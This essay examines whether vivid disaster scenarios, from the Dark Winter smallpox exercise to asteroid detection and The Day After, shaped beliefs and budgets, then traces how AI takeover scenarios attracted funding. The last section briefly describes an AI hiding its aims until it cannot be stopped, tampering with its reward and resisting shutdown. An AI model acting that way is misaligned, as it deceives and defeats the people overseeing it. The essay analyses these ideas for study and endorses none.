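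In this exercise, the largest errors came from specialists on the country concerned who were also what Tetlock calls foxes, people who draw on many ideas. Foxes generally predict better than hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory, but here the hedgehogs avoided the problem by dismissing the odd scenarios. Specialists know enough to fill in any story with convincing detail, and open-minded ones are willing to try. Researchers on existential risk tend to value both expertise and open-mindedness, so they have some reason to worry about their own judgment after hours of writing scenarios.

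### A 45-minute course

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test, with a better result for scenarios. In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community began a tournament in which five university teams competed to predict world events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues describe their team's experiment in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). In the first year they randomly assigned forecasters to no training, a course in scenarios or a course in probability. Each course took about 45 minutes.

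The forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and could revise their answers until a question closed. The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

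Scenario training made forecasts modestly more accurate than no training, and probability training helped a little more. In a question's first week, people working alone scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). People working in teams scored 0.42, 0.36 and 0.35. By the last week, teams with scenario training (0.24) did slightly worse than untrained teams (0.22), while teams with probability training scored 0.19. Scenarios may help most at the start, when forecasters haven't yet thought of the main possibilities, but a difference of 0.02 in one subgroup could easily be chance.

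Mellers and colleagues dropped the scenario course after the first year and kept the probability course. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years of tournaments.

Scenarios made Tetlock's experts worse and these forecasters better, but the two groups used them differently. The experts on Canada and Japan imagined one specific future after another and then gave probabilities. The forecasters in the trial took a course in which they practised thinking of new futures and drawing decision trees. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, adds that they learned to question their assumptions and to consider best and worst cases. The course also warned them against predicting too much change, telling incoherent stories and giving the possible outcomes probabilities that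 added up to more than 100 percent. It therefore taught them to avoid the mistake that the experts on Canada had made.

The probability course instead taught forecasters to look for a base rate, meaning how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable past cases, and to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels. This works well for forecasting whether an Italian prime minister will stay in office, because many governments have fallen before. Human extinction has no base rate, so probability training might have a smaller advantage over scenario training there, or none. Nobody can check this, because the tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasts about extinction cannot be scored that way.

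The trial also doesn't show whether the forecasters benefited from imagining more futures or only from the scenario course's warnings about sums and coherence. To find out, researchers would need to give one group only the warnings. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the general evidence that scenario planning counters bias as mixed, which is fair because the two best-known tests had opposite results.

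### Six likely steps and five unlikely routes

Warnings about the arithmetic matter because a chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose the story of the laboratory pandemic has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. A reader could agree with every step and finish convinced, but the chance of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. Suppose the author then adds that one government hides its cases to protect the tourist season. This detail makes the story more believable because it explains why the world reacted late. But it is 90 percent likely given everything else, so adding it lowers the probability of the whole story to about 24 percent.

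Critics of long, dated stories such as AI 2027 can always make this calculation, and they are right about the exact story, but it shows much less about the danger in general. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 4 percent chance. Each of the five stories will probably turn out false, yet the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent. If the five ways are instead independent, so that more than one could occur, the chance is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent.

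People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, illustrates this with seven events. If they are independent and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all seven happen is about 48 percent, which is lower than people expect. If each has a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is about 52 percent, which is higher than people expect. The risk of human extinction in the next century is of this second kind, because extinction could come from any of several dangers or from something nobody has foreseen. Yudkowsky remarks that a list of alternatives makes an awkward prophecy. A single story is easier to tell, so an author may persuade readers that one exact sequence of events is likely and still leave them underestimating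 the overall risk of extinction.

The argument from many routes can also go wrong, because all five routes may depend on the same step. If each requires AI systems that can run a company without human help, and the chance of anyone building such systems in the period is 10 percent, the total cannot be more than 10 percent, however many routes there are. Loosemore defended futurists who offer several partly independent arguments on the ground that nobody can say exactly how far the arguments depend on one another. That uncertainty is a good reason not to dismiss the futurists for failing to multiply correctly, but it is also a reason to distrust a total reached by simply adding up the routes' probabilities.

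Picturing each route may itself inflate the 4 percent estimate. If people say 4 percent for each of five routes when they should say 2, the total doubles from 10 percent to 20. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities that added up to 158 percent after working through routes one by one. A researcher who argues from many routes to disaster should therefore list the routes to safety with equal care and check that the probabilities on the two lists add up to 100 percent.

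### Floods nobody remembers

Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early collection of essays on the subject, gives two opposing warnings. The first is that people neglect disasters they have never experienced. He cites research on flood plains, where residents refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and managers assume they need not worry about anything worse than the worst recent flood. Dams and levees can raise the average yearly loss, because they stop small floods and people then feel safe enough to build closer to the river, where a rare large flood does far more damage. People may underestimate the risk of human extinction for the same reason, since it has never happened.

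The second warning is about detail. Yudkowsky describes a study by Johnson and colleagues in which researchers asked separate groups of business students, who were about to travel to Bangkok, what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average, students would pay $17.19 for cover on the flight home from Thailand, $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and $7.44 for the entire trip. The first group would pay more than twice as much as the third, even though the third group's policy also covered the flight home.

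He thought the same could happen with global risks. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese attack with nanotechnology than for a defence against such an attack from anyone, although the defence would be more useful. The security expert Bruce Schneier had similarly complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against plots out of films while taking resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Detailed reassurance is just as dangerous, because a story in which a UN commission develops a technology first, keeps it from spreading and then builds a perfect shield may leave people feeling safe, even though any one of those steps could fail.

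A vivid scenario can therefore make people less likely to neglect a danger, but more likely to give too much weight to the details of the story. A resident who reads a realistic account of a river flooding over a levee may finally buy insurance, but may also insist on a policy that covers only flooding from that levee. A century of river levels can show whether the resident's new estimate of the risk is too high, but a reader whose estimate of extinction doubles after an AI takeover story cannot tell from the change alone whether they had been neglecting the danger or were swayed by the story's details.

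## Did earlier disaster scenarios change what governments did?

Hearings, contracts and budgets are dated, so it is fairly easy to find out whether a government spent more on a danger after its officials had rehearsed it, but much harder to find out whether the rehearsal was the reason. The best-known test case is Dark Winter, an exercise in June 2001 that imagined a smallpox attack on the United States. The September 11 attacks came less than three months later, letters containing anthrax spores followed that autumn, and either could have led to more spending without the exercise.

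### Smallpox in Oklahoma City

The idea for the Dark Winter exercise came from John Hamre, head of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, according to the organisers' own account (Center for Health Security, *Dark Winter*). Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies designed and ran it with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a non-profit research company. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, in Oklahoma City, paid for it. At a congressional hearing that July, Hamre named a second funder, the McCormick Tribune Foundation, and stressed that neither the government nor a contractor had put up the money (House Committee on Government Reform, *Combating Terrorism*, 2002). But the Hopkins centre's founder, D. A. Henderson, and his colleagues had been calling for far more spending on biodefence.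 Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, set up the centre in 1998.

Twelve current and former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June to simulate the National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president. James Woolsey played the director of the CIA, a post he had once held, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists asked questions at a mock press conference.

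The story was set in December 2002. Terrorists had secretly released smallpox virus in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, infecting 3,000 people. The players knew only of 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City and more suspected cases there and in two other states. Smallpox killed about 30 percent of those who caught it, and there was no treatment. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so the designers assumed that only about a fifth of Americans still had any immunity.

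The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of 280 million people. Keating wanted to promise a dose to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours, which would have used more than a quarter of the supply. The council decided to vaccinate patients' contacts and the health and public safety workers in the affected states, and to reserve some doses for the armed forces. Six days into the scenario, 1.25 million doses remained. By the third meeting, on day 13, the vaccine had run out, 16,000 people in 25 states had fallen ill and 1,000 had died. Texas had closed its border to Oklahomans without proof of vaccination.

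The exercise ended soon afterwards, but one of its last briefing slides projected the epidemic to early February, with 3 million cases and 1 million deaths. In the script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), a note on the slide describes these numbers as "highly speculative". CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reported that the health experts in the scenario expected to contain the outbreak and gave 3 million as the worst case. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, gave O'Toole's estimate without these caveats, as 3 million infected and 1 million dead, with no end in sight.

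### Ten new cases from every old one

The worst case depends heavily on how many people each patient infects. The designers assumed ten, and the slide shows three rounds of transmission at that rate over about seven weeks. If the attack infects N people and each patient infects R more, the number of new cases after k rounds of transmission is N × Rᵏ. Each outbreak in the table starts with the same 3,000 people.

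| People infected by each patient | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as in Dark Winter | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

Lowering the rate from ten to three makes the last round 37 times smaller, so anyone using the exercise to decide how much vaccine to buy needed to know where the figure of ten came from.

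Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The median transmission rate in the first round of spread was two. The rate was one or less in about half the outbreaks but reached 38 in the worst. The median was 12 in outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals and one in those that stayed in the community. It was one when doctors diagnosed the first patient correctly and five when they did not. The largest outbreak had 134 cases.

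A rate of ten is therefore believable for the first round after a secret attack, when patients would be in crowded emergency rooms and few doctors would have seen smallpox before. It is much harder to defend for three rounds in a row, because health workers controlled all 30 of the outbreaks with detailed records, generally by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts.

The players, however, saw a briefing slide that put the historical figure at 13 to 20 new infections per case. Bhatnagar's team published its review five years later, but researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, were already using lower figures in 2001. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, assumed that each patient infected three others, and noted that even this was well above most historical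 averages. In *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, published by Fox News, a critic used CDC research to argue that Dark Winter might be badly flawed. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, in 1977, had 161 contacts, and none of the 12 who were unvaccinated and had met the patient face to face fell ill.

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, made a broader criticism in a 2005 monograph for the US Army War College. He objected to the transmission rate and also thought biodefence advocates were exaggerating what terrorists could do. *Pitt Med* had told readers that a scientist with a little seed virus and a competent colleague or two could start producing smallpox with about $200,000 of basic equipment. Leitenberg thought such claims made a very difficult project sound easy. If he was right, the scenario would not have deserved so much attention even with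 a more realistic transmission rate, because the attack itself was too unlikely.

The designers reasonably replied that no outbreak on record had begun with thousands of people infected at once in a mobile and largely unvaccinated population, so the median transmission rate of past outbreaks might be a poor guide. In their paper on the exercise, they argued that a lower rate would have been too optimistic, and said that their assumptions were not meant as definitive predictions. Yet they later moved to a centre that assumed much lower rates for Atlantic Storm, a smallpox exercise it held in January 2005. In that exercise, each of the first patients infected three people, and each patient in the next round infected a quarter of a person on average (Center for Health Security, 2022). At those rates, 3,000 first infections would lead to 9,000 cases in the next round and 2,250 in the round after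 that.

### An unmeasurable threat

The designers of Dark Winter studied 34 European outbreaks and modelled theirs on the one in Yugoslavia in 1972. In *Unprepared*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff argues that they chose it because its high transmission rate would produce a cascading crisis, although other rates were more likely. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) criticises the exercise for ignoring the social conditions in which the Yugoslav epidemic developed.

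Lakoff argues more broadly that biodefence advocates used the exercise to persuade officials. In the late 1990s, they were competing for officials' attention with nuclear proliferation, the Y2K computer bug and the rise of China. They could not show that a smallpox attack was likely, because nobody had carried out a biological attack on that scale. Henderson himself said the likelihood was small. Talks and articles about the effects of an attack had not made officials feel any urgency, so the advocates put influential people through a simulated one. The designers wrote that they wanted to raise awareness among senior security experts and prompt action. *Pitt Med* describes the purpose as shocking influential people in Washington, and O'Toole told the magazine that the exercise had "succeeded magnificently".

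The game seems to have affected its players, judging by what they said afterwards. Keating told Congress he was astonished that the country had not prepared. John White, a former deputy secretary of defence, admitted that he had been tentative for much of the game because the subject was so unfamiliar. The organisers also showed a video of the imaginary outbreak to people who had not played. Christopher Shays, who chaired the July hearing, said that watching it felt like being in the middle of a film, and that when he asked his staff how the government finally got control, they told him it hadn't.

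Lakoff thinks that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) says in its abstract that the players' key decisions affected how the scenario developed. These accounts can both be true, because the players decided who got the vaccine, but the designers had set the size of the attack, the speed of the spread and the number of doses, which together ensured that the vaccine would run out.

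That limits what anyone could learn from the exercise. One of its published lessons was that a shortage of vaccine severely restricts a government's options, but the designers had built the shortage into the scenario. We can learn a little more from the quarrels over who was in charge, because real politicians had them without a script. When the council discussed isolating people, Keating warned that he and his fellow governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies". But the designers had also steered the players towards this subject, because poor coordination between federal and state officials was one of the problems they wanted to illustrate.

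None of this required anyone to believe that an attack was probable. Shays opened his hearing by saying it was better to be "scared by the improbable possibility" than unprepared for a real attack. This is a good argument for some preparation, but it gives no basis for deciding how much, and it applies equally to any danger that someone could film convincingly.

### Testimony, vaccine and money

Congress took an interest in Dark Winter before September 11. The House held a hearing within a month of the exercise, and the leaders of a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats decided to hold one too. The Senate hearing took place on 25 October, after someone had sent anthrax to the Senate. According to the Senate Committee on Armed Services' *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002), the subcommittee's chairman, Mary Landrieu, thanked her staff for organising the hearing without their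 usual rooms, phones and fax machines.

It is less clear that the exercise changed the senators' minds. Senator Max Cleland recalled that about a week before September 11, he asked Landrieu and Pat Roberts, her predecessor as chairman, what they considered the greatest threat to the country. Both said a bioterrorist attack. But Roberts had been hearing that answer from expert witnesses for nearly three years, so he didn't need Dark Winter to give him the idea. Carl Levin, who chaired the full committee, said the exercise had helped to speed up a change in thinking, which probably describes its effect on most of the senators.

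Demand for briefings grew enormously after September 11. NNBW's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism* reported that Larsen was briefing senior officials and members of Congress almost nonstop. He carried a vial of harmless white powder in his jacket, and said that Vice President Dick Cheney had recently asked him what a biological weapon looked like. Cheney had already seen the video. emptywheel's *The Anthrax Prosecutor* (2008) quotes the journalist Jane Mayer's account that Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis "Scooter" Libby, showed it to him, and that Cheney was so struck by it that he insisted on a briefing for the rest of the real National Security Council.

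*Pitt Med* makes the strongest claim for the exercise, reporting that O'Toole and others briefed Cheney in September 2001 and that the government ordered new vaccine within the week. The magazine had some reason to be generous, since O'Toole's group had just moved to Pittsburgh. But Libby told the *Washington Post* that although the briefing was dramatic, "we were well on this road already". The journalist Jeremy Scahill repeats the remark in *Germ Boys and Yes Men*. Libby had published a novel about a smallpox epidemic in 1996, so he at least had been thinking about the subject for years.

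The vaccine purchases support Libby. Dark Winter's script includes a CDC contract for 40 million new doses, with the first deliveries due in 2004, so the government had decided to buy vaccine before the exercise. The government increased the amount afterwards. By March 2002 the manufacturer, Acambis, was under contract for 209 million doses, and the stockpile later reached 300 million, enough for everyone in the country.

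Spending on civilian biodefence at the Department of Health and Human Services rose even faster, from $271 million in 2001 to nearly $3 billion in 2002, according to *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (Rose, 2006). By 2005 all federal departments together were spending about $7.5 billion a year on biodefence and preparedness. Rose has no doubt that the anthrax letters were the catalyst.

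He is surely right about total spending. In the eleven weeks between the exercise and September 11, Dark Winter led to a hearing and plans for another, but no comparable jump in spending. After Congress received anthrax in the post, the government would have spent heavily on biodefence even without the exercise.

The anthrax letters do less to explain why the government bought so much smallpox vaccine. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and antibiotics can treat it. Rose found that most public health experts saw no obvious reason to think the letters had made a smallpox attack more likely. Dark Winter may have supplied the connection, since it had shown officials a smallpox attack in detail. But there are two other explanations. Government biodefence experts had agreed in 1999 that smallpox was the main biological threat, and the health officials Rose interviewed consistently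 linked the administration's interest in smallpox to its fear that Iraq might have biological weapons.

The size of the stockpile also suggests that officials were planning for a very large attack. Meltzer and colleagues concluded that 40 million doses would probably be enough. In their model, an attack that infected 100 people led to about 4,200 cases before quarantine and vaccination stopped it, and past campaigns had used a median of 2,155 doses per case. That comes to about 9 million doses, so 40 million left a wide margin. If the attack infected 3,000 people instead, as in Dark Winter, the same calculation gives 30 times as many cases and about 270 million doses. Nobody has shown that officials reasoned this way, but anyone planning for that scenario would have wanted roughly the stockpile that the government bought.

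Officials had less success in getting people vaccinated. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a programme to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers and then as many as 10 million people. Scientific American reported that the programme was based partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, the gravest of which was Dark Winter. By the end of 2003 only about 39,000 people had received the vaccine. The briefings had persuaded senior officials, but reports of heart problems put off many health workers, who had to take the risk themselves, and the government had begun without a proper plan to compensate anyone the vaccine harmed.

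Meanwhile, the health department was developing a more careful way to study the same danger, asking three groups of modellers to simulate smallpox attacks using shared assumptions. McKenzie (2004), in *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*, reports that their early results agreed in general terms that finding patients quickly and vaccinating the people around them should work. Each model's assumptions were explicit, so a reader could change the transmission rate and see what happened, which the players of Dark Winter could not do.

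Dark Winter also led to more exercises. Hamre had told Congress that the country would need many more, and the CDC later paid RAND to design and run a national programme of public health exercises. The money came from the increased biodefence budget, so the anthrax letters were partly responsible for these exercises too.

Dark Winter alone would probably have led to some more hearings and a modest increase in the biodefense budget. The budget would probably have risen sharply after the attacks of 2001 even without the exercise, though perhaps with a smaller share for smallpox.

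### Clade X and Event 201

O'Toole's old group later returned to Johns Hopkins as the Center for Health Security. Open Philanthropy, a donor from the existential risk community, gave the centre $16 million in 2017 and paid for its next big exercise, Clade X, held in Washington on 15 May 2018. In the scenario, a group that wants to shrink the human population releases an engineered virus that kills 150 million people. O'Toole was now one of the players, as was Margaret Hamburg, who had played the health secretary in Dark Winter.

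The centre drew six recommendations from Clade X, including that the United States should be able to make vaccines and drugs for a new disease within months instead of years, build a stronger public health system, and plan how its hospitals would cope with a catastrophic pandemic. In the same month, the White House broke up the National Security Council directorate that dealt with pandemics and moved its staff into other offices. The government published a national biodefence strategy that September, but it can't be credited to Clade X because Congress had ordered it in 2016.

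The centre held Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, and Open Philanthropy again helped fund it. In the scenario, a new coronavirus spreads from pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in eighteen months. The players, mostly from business, international organisations and public health, discussed how companies and governments could share supplies, keep trade going and deal with false rumours.

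The three organisers published their recommendations in January 2020, when a real coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan, so no government could have acted on them in time. Clade X had come out twenty months earlier, which was long enough to restock masks or write a hospital plan, though not to rebuild a public health system. Yet when COVID-19 arrived, the United States was short of masks, tests and protective clothing. Companies did produce vaccines within a year, much as Clade X's organisers had hoped, but they relied on years of earlier research and on billions of dollars that governments spent after the pandemic began.

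Both exercises received much attention, some of it from conspiracy theorists who thought Event 201 had been a plan for the pandemic. There is little evidence that either changed government spending before COVID-19. They are better evidence that a donor can shape scenarios, because Open Philanthropy was already worried about pandemics and paid people to show others why.

### *The Day After*

Herman Kahn wrote his scenarios of nuclear war for generals and officials, but about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The television film follows people in and around Kansas City before and after a Soviet nuclear attack. Three weeks earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had told newspaper readers about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and chill the planet. He and four colleagues published their calculations in *Science* that December.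 In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the interior of continents fell to between −15 and −25°C.

The film gave researchers a rare chance to measure how a scenario affects public opinion, because its broadcast date was known in advance. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found that opinions on nuclear policy had hardly moved. They called the results "unexpected" in the title of their 1986 article. Most viewers had probably formed their opinions already. By 1983 Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for nearly forty years, and the campaign to freeze their number had drawn perhaps a million people to a protest in New York the year before. This fits the Norwegian experiment on terrorism, in which picturing an already familiar danger did not raise people's estimates of the risk.

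The film's most important viewer was President Ronald Reagan, who saw it at Camp David on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a warmer speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles. The film may not have led to either. Reagan had already said publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, so the film did not give him that idea. His diary entry also concluded that there must never be a nuclear war and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent, and someone who wanted more missiles could have agreed with both conclusions.

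Reagan had other reasons to worry that autumn. A NATO exercise in November alarmed some Soviet officials, and Reagan learned of their fears in the following months. The missile treaty also depended on a willing Soviet leader, and Gorbachev did not take power until 1985.

The nuclear winter studies may have had more influence on the two leaders' beliefs. In a February 1985 interview, Reagan compared nuclear winter with the cold summer that followed a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to him and his colleagues. Unlike the film, the studies made a claim that other scientists could test. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model and found much weaker cooling, which some people called a "nuclear autumn". Researchers still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

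American spending did not follow the message of *The Day After*. Reagan had announced a programme to shoot down missiles in March 1983, months before he saw the film, and by 1987 Congress was giving it more than $3 billion a year. The film and nuclear winter both drew enormous attention and may have strengthened Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons, but no budget item can be traced to either.

### Counting asteroids

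Asteroids are the only danger in this group whose frequency scientists could calculate, using craters and estimates of how many large objects cross the Earth's orbit. In 1990 the US House of Representatives asked NASA to study the problem, and two years later a committee under the astronomer David Morrison proposed a search called Spaceguard. The committee took the name from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, in which governments set up a warning system after an asteroid destroys part of Italy.

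The committee based its argument on each person's risk of dying in an impact. An object more than a kilometre or two across might hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years and kill a quarter of humanity. That gives each person a one in 2 million chance of dying this way in a given year (1/500,000 × 1/4), or about one in 27,000 over a 75-year life. In 1994 Morrison and Clark Chapman published a slightly higher risk, one in 20,000, and pointed out that this was close to an American's risk of dying in a plane crash.

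The same reasoning showed what equipment NASA needed. Smaller objects hit more often but do only local damage, so most of the expected deaths came from the large ones. There were perhaps one or two thousand of these, and astronomers could find nearly all of them with six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run. No scenario of an engineered plague has ever made it so clear what to buy. Yet NASA did not build the telescopes, and for several years it kept spending only about $1 million a year on the search.

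In July 1994 more than twenty pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, and some left dark marks as wide as the Earth. While the pieces were still falling, a House committee voted to have NASA plan how to find, within ten years, the objects larger than a kilometre that could threaten the Earth. The impacts barely changed estimates of the risk to the Earth, but they let politicians watch such a collision on live television.

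In May 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre within ten years. It also raised its spending on the search by $2 million, to roughly $3 million a year. The film *Deep Impact*, in which a comet hits the Atlantic, had opened about two weeks before, and *Armageddon* followed in July. The films could not have had much to do with the goal, since NASA's advisers had recommended much the same thing in 1995. Astronomers had also briefly announced in March 1998 that a real asteroid might pass dangerously close in 2028. *Deep Impact* may have made the spending increase easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that it did.

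By 2011 NASA had found more than 90 percent of the large objects, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Its budget for near-Earth objects was still $4 million in 2009 but reached $40 million in 2014, according to its inspector general. Congress had set a harder target in 2005, for objects down to 140 metres. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people.

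Asteroid detection is therefore the clearest case of a scenario affecting spending. The calculation determined what NASA would look for, and the comet that hit Jupiter helped persuade Congress to ask for the search. The sums were tiny compared with those for biodefence, where spending changed far more, but Dark Winter had at most some influence on how the government divided the biodefence money. There is good evidence that *The Day After*, Clade X and Event 201 drew attention, but very little that they changed spending. In both cases where budgets grew, politicians had recently seen a real event, the comet impact in one case and anthrax in their own mail in the other.

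## How did AI takeover scenarios come to attract existential risk funding?

No AI system has ever taken control from humanity, so donors who fear a takeover have had no event like the comet impact on Jupiter or the anthrax letters. In 2014 the two largest institutes that studied existential risk as a whole had budgets of about $1.1 million a year each. In 2026 Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety. Its leaders have published many of their reasons over the years, so we can see roughly what part takeover scenarios played.

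### Two small institutes

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it began working on the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that such an AI might wipe out humanity. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks of every kind.

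Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was MIRI's lead donor. Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind, which set out to build AGI. So people who feared powerful AI shared a backer with people trying to build it long before either group had much money.

Bostrom discussed these ideas with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade and drew on them for his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the book's takeover scenario, an AI becomes good at improving itself, hides its aims while people can still stop it, and acts openly once they no longer can. An AI could do this without hating anyone. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclips. The takeover scenario has almost no dates or characters and is close to a bare threat model.

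### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Holden Karnofsky first heard these arguments in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He later led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and described how his views had changed in its 2016 document *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

At first Holden Karnofsky found the subject fascinating and accepted that a very powerful AI would not necessarily share human values. But almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's work, and he assumed that the experts had a good counterargument they weren't bothering to make. In 2012 he published his best guess at that counterargument, which was that engineers could build advanced AI as a tool that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, rather than as an agent that acts on its own to reach a goal.

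Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He began to suspect that their colleagues had no counterargument and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it got a great deal of praise, some of it from public figures. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none that he saw from AI researchers used his argument about tools. A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that he had been wrong to think AI researchers had unstated counterarguments.

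By his own account, he was persuaded by the attention other people paid to the scenario, which he took as evidence of what experts thought, and not by its vividness. He had already known the story for seven years. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and a well-written book may have affected him more than he noticed. But he wrote down his objections in 2011 and 2012, so he did not invent them afterwards to make the change look reasonable.

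Karnofsky took the lack of good criticism as evidence that the takeover scenario was sound, but it was only modest evidence, because researchers seldom write careful rebuttals of ideas they think are silly. He also concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. This made the people who had developed the scenario the nearest thing to experts on whether it was realistic. He may well have been right, but the people who first propose almost any new danger would also be the nearest thing to experts on it.

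### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped pay for a round of AI safety grants at the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk had given $10 million. In May 2016 it made AI a major priority. Karnofsky set out the case that month in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the three criteria by which Open Philanthropy chose its causes: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it), and tractability (how much further work would help).

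Effective altruists often combine the three by multiplication:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (% by which an extra dollar increases the resources)

The last factor explains why these donors like small fields. An extra $1 million adds 20 percent to the resources of a $5 million field but only 0.02 percent to the resources of a $5 billion field. If the problems were equally important and tractable, the money would do a thousand times more good in the small field.

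Karnofsky based his case for importance on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that it would arrive within twenty years. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would try to prevent it, but that the stakes were high enough to make up for this.

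He thought the cause was neglected because most AI researchers did not work on the risks, and he knew of no private funder on Musk's scale. In 2015 he had worried that it was no longer neglected. If the reception of *Superintelligence* had persuaded him, it might have persuaded other donors too, and the cause would no longer have been a good one to fund by the time he came to believe in it.

His biggest reservation had been tractability, because work done decades early on an unknown technology could easily be useless. He came to think that researchers could already study some of the problems. For instance, a system that learns by maximising a reward might learn to tamper with its reward signal and then resist being switched off. Even if early research on such problems led nowhere, grants could help train people who would be useful later.

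Open Philanthropy also asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had spoken to 25 by the time Karnofsky published. It found fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers it suspected were very sceptical declined. Most of those who did talk had given the subject little thought, so their general support didn't add much.

### A tiny chance of a vast loss

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can spend $10 million on malaria nets that will save 2,000 lives, or on research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The research will almost certainly save nobody, but with 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation (8 billion ÷ 1 million). By this measure, it looks four times as good as the nets.

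The gap is far larger if the donor also counts people who have not been born. If 10^16 more people could be born as long as humanity survives, the same research is worth 10 billion lives. The nets would then be the better choice only if the research lowered the risk by less than one in 5 trillion (2,000 ÷ 10^16). Nobody can tell a chance of one in 5 trillion from zero, so in practice the size of the imagined future determines which choice looks better.

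Karnofsky had rejected this argument in 2012. He recalled many of MIRI's supporters telling him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. Such reasoning is usually called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that it outweighs your disbelief. Open Philanthropy notes that the term came from MIRI, which consistently opposed such arguments.

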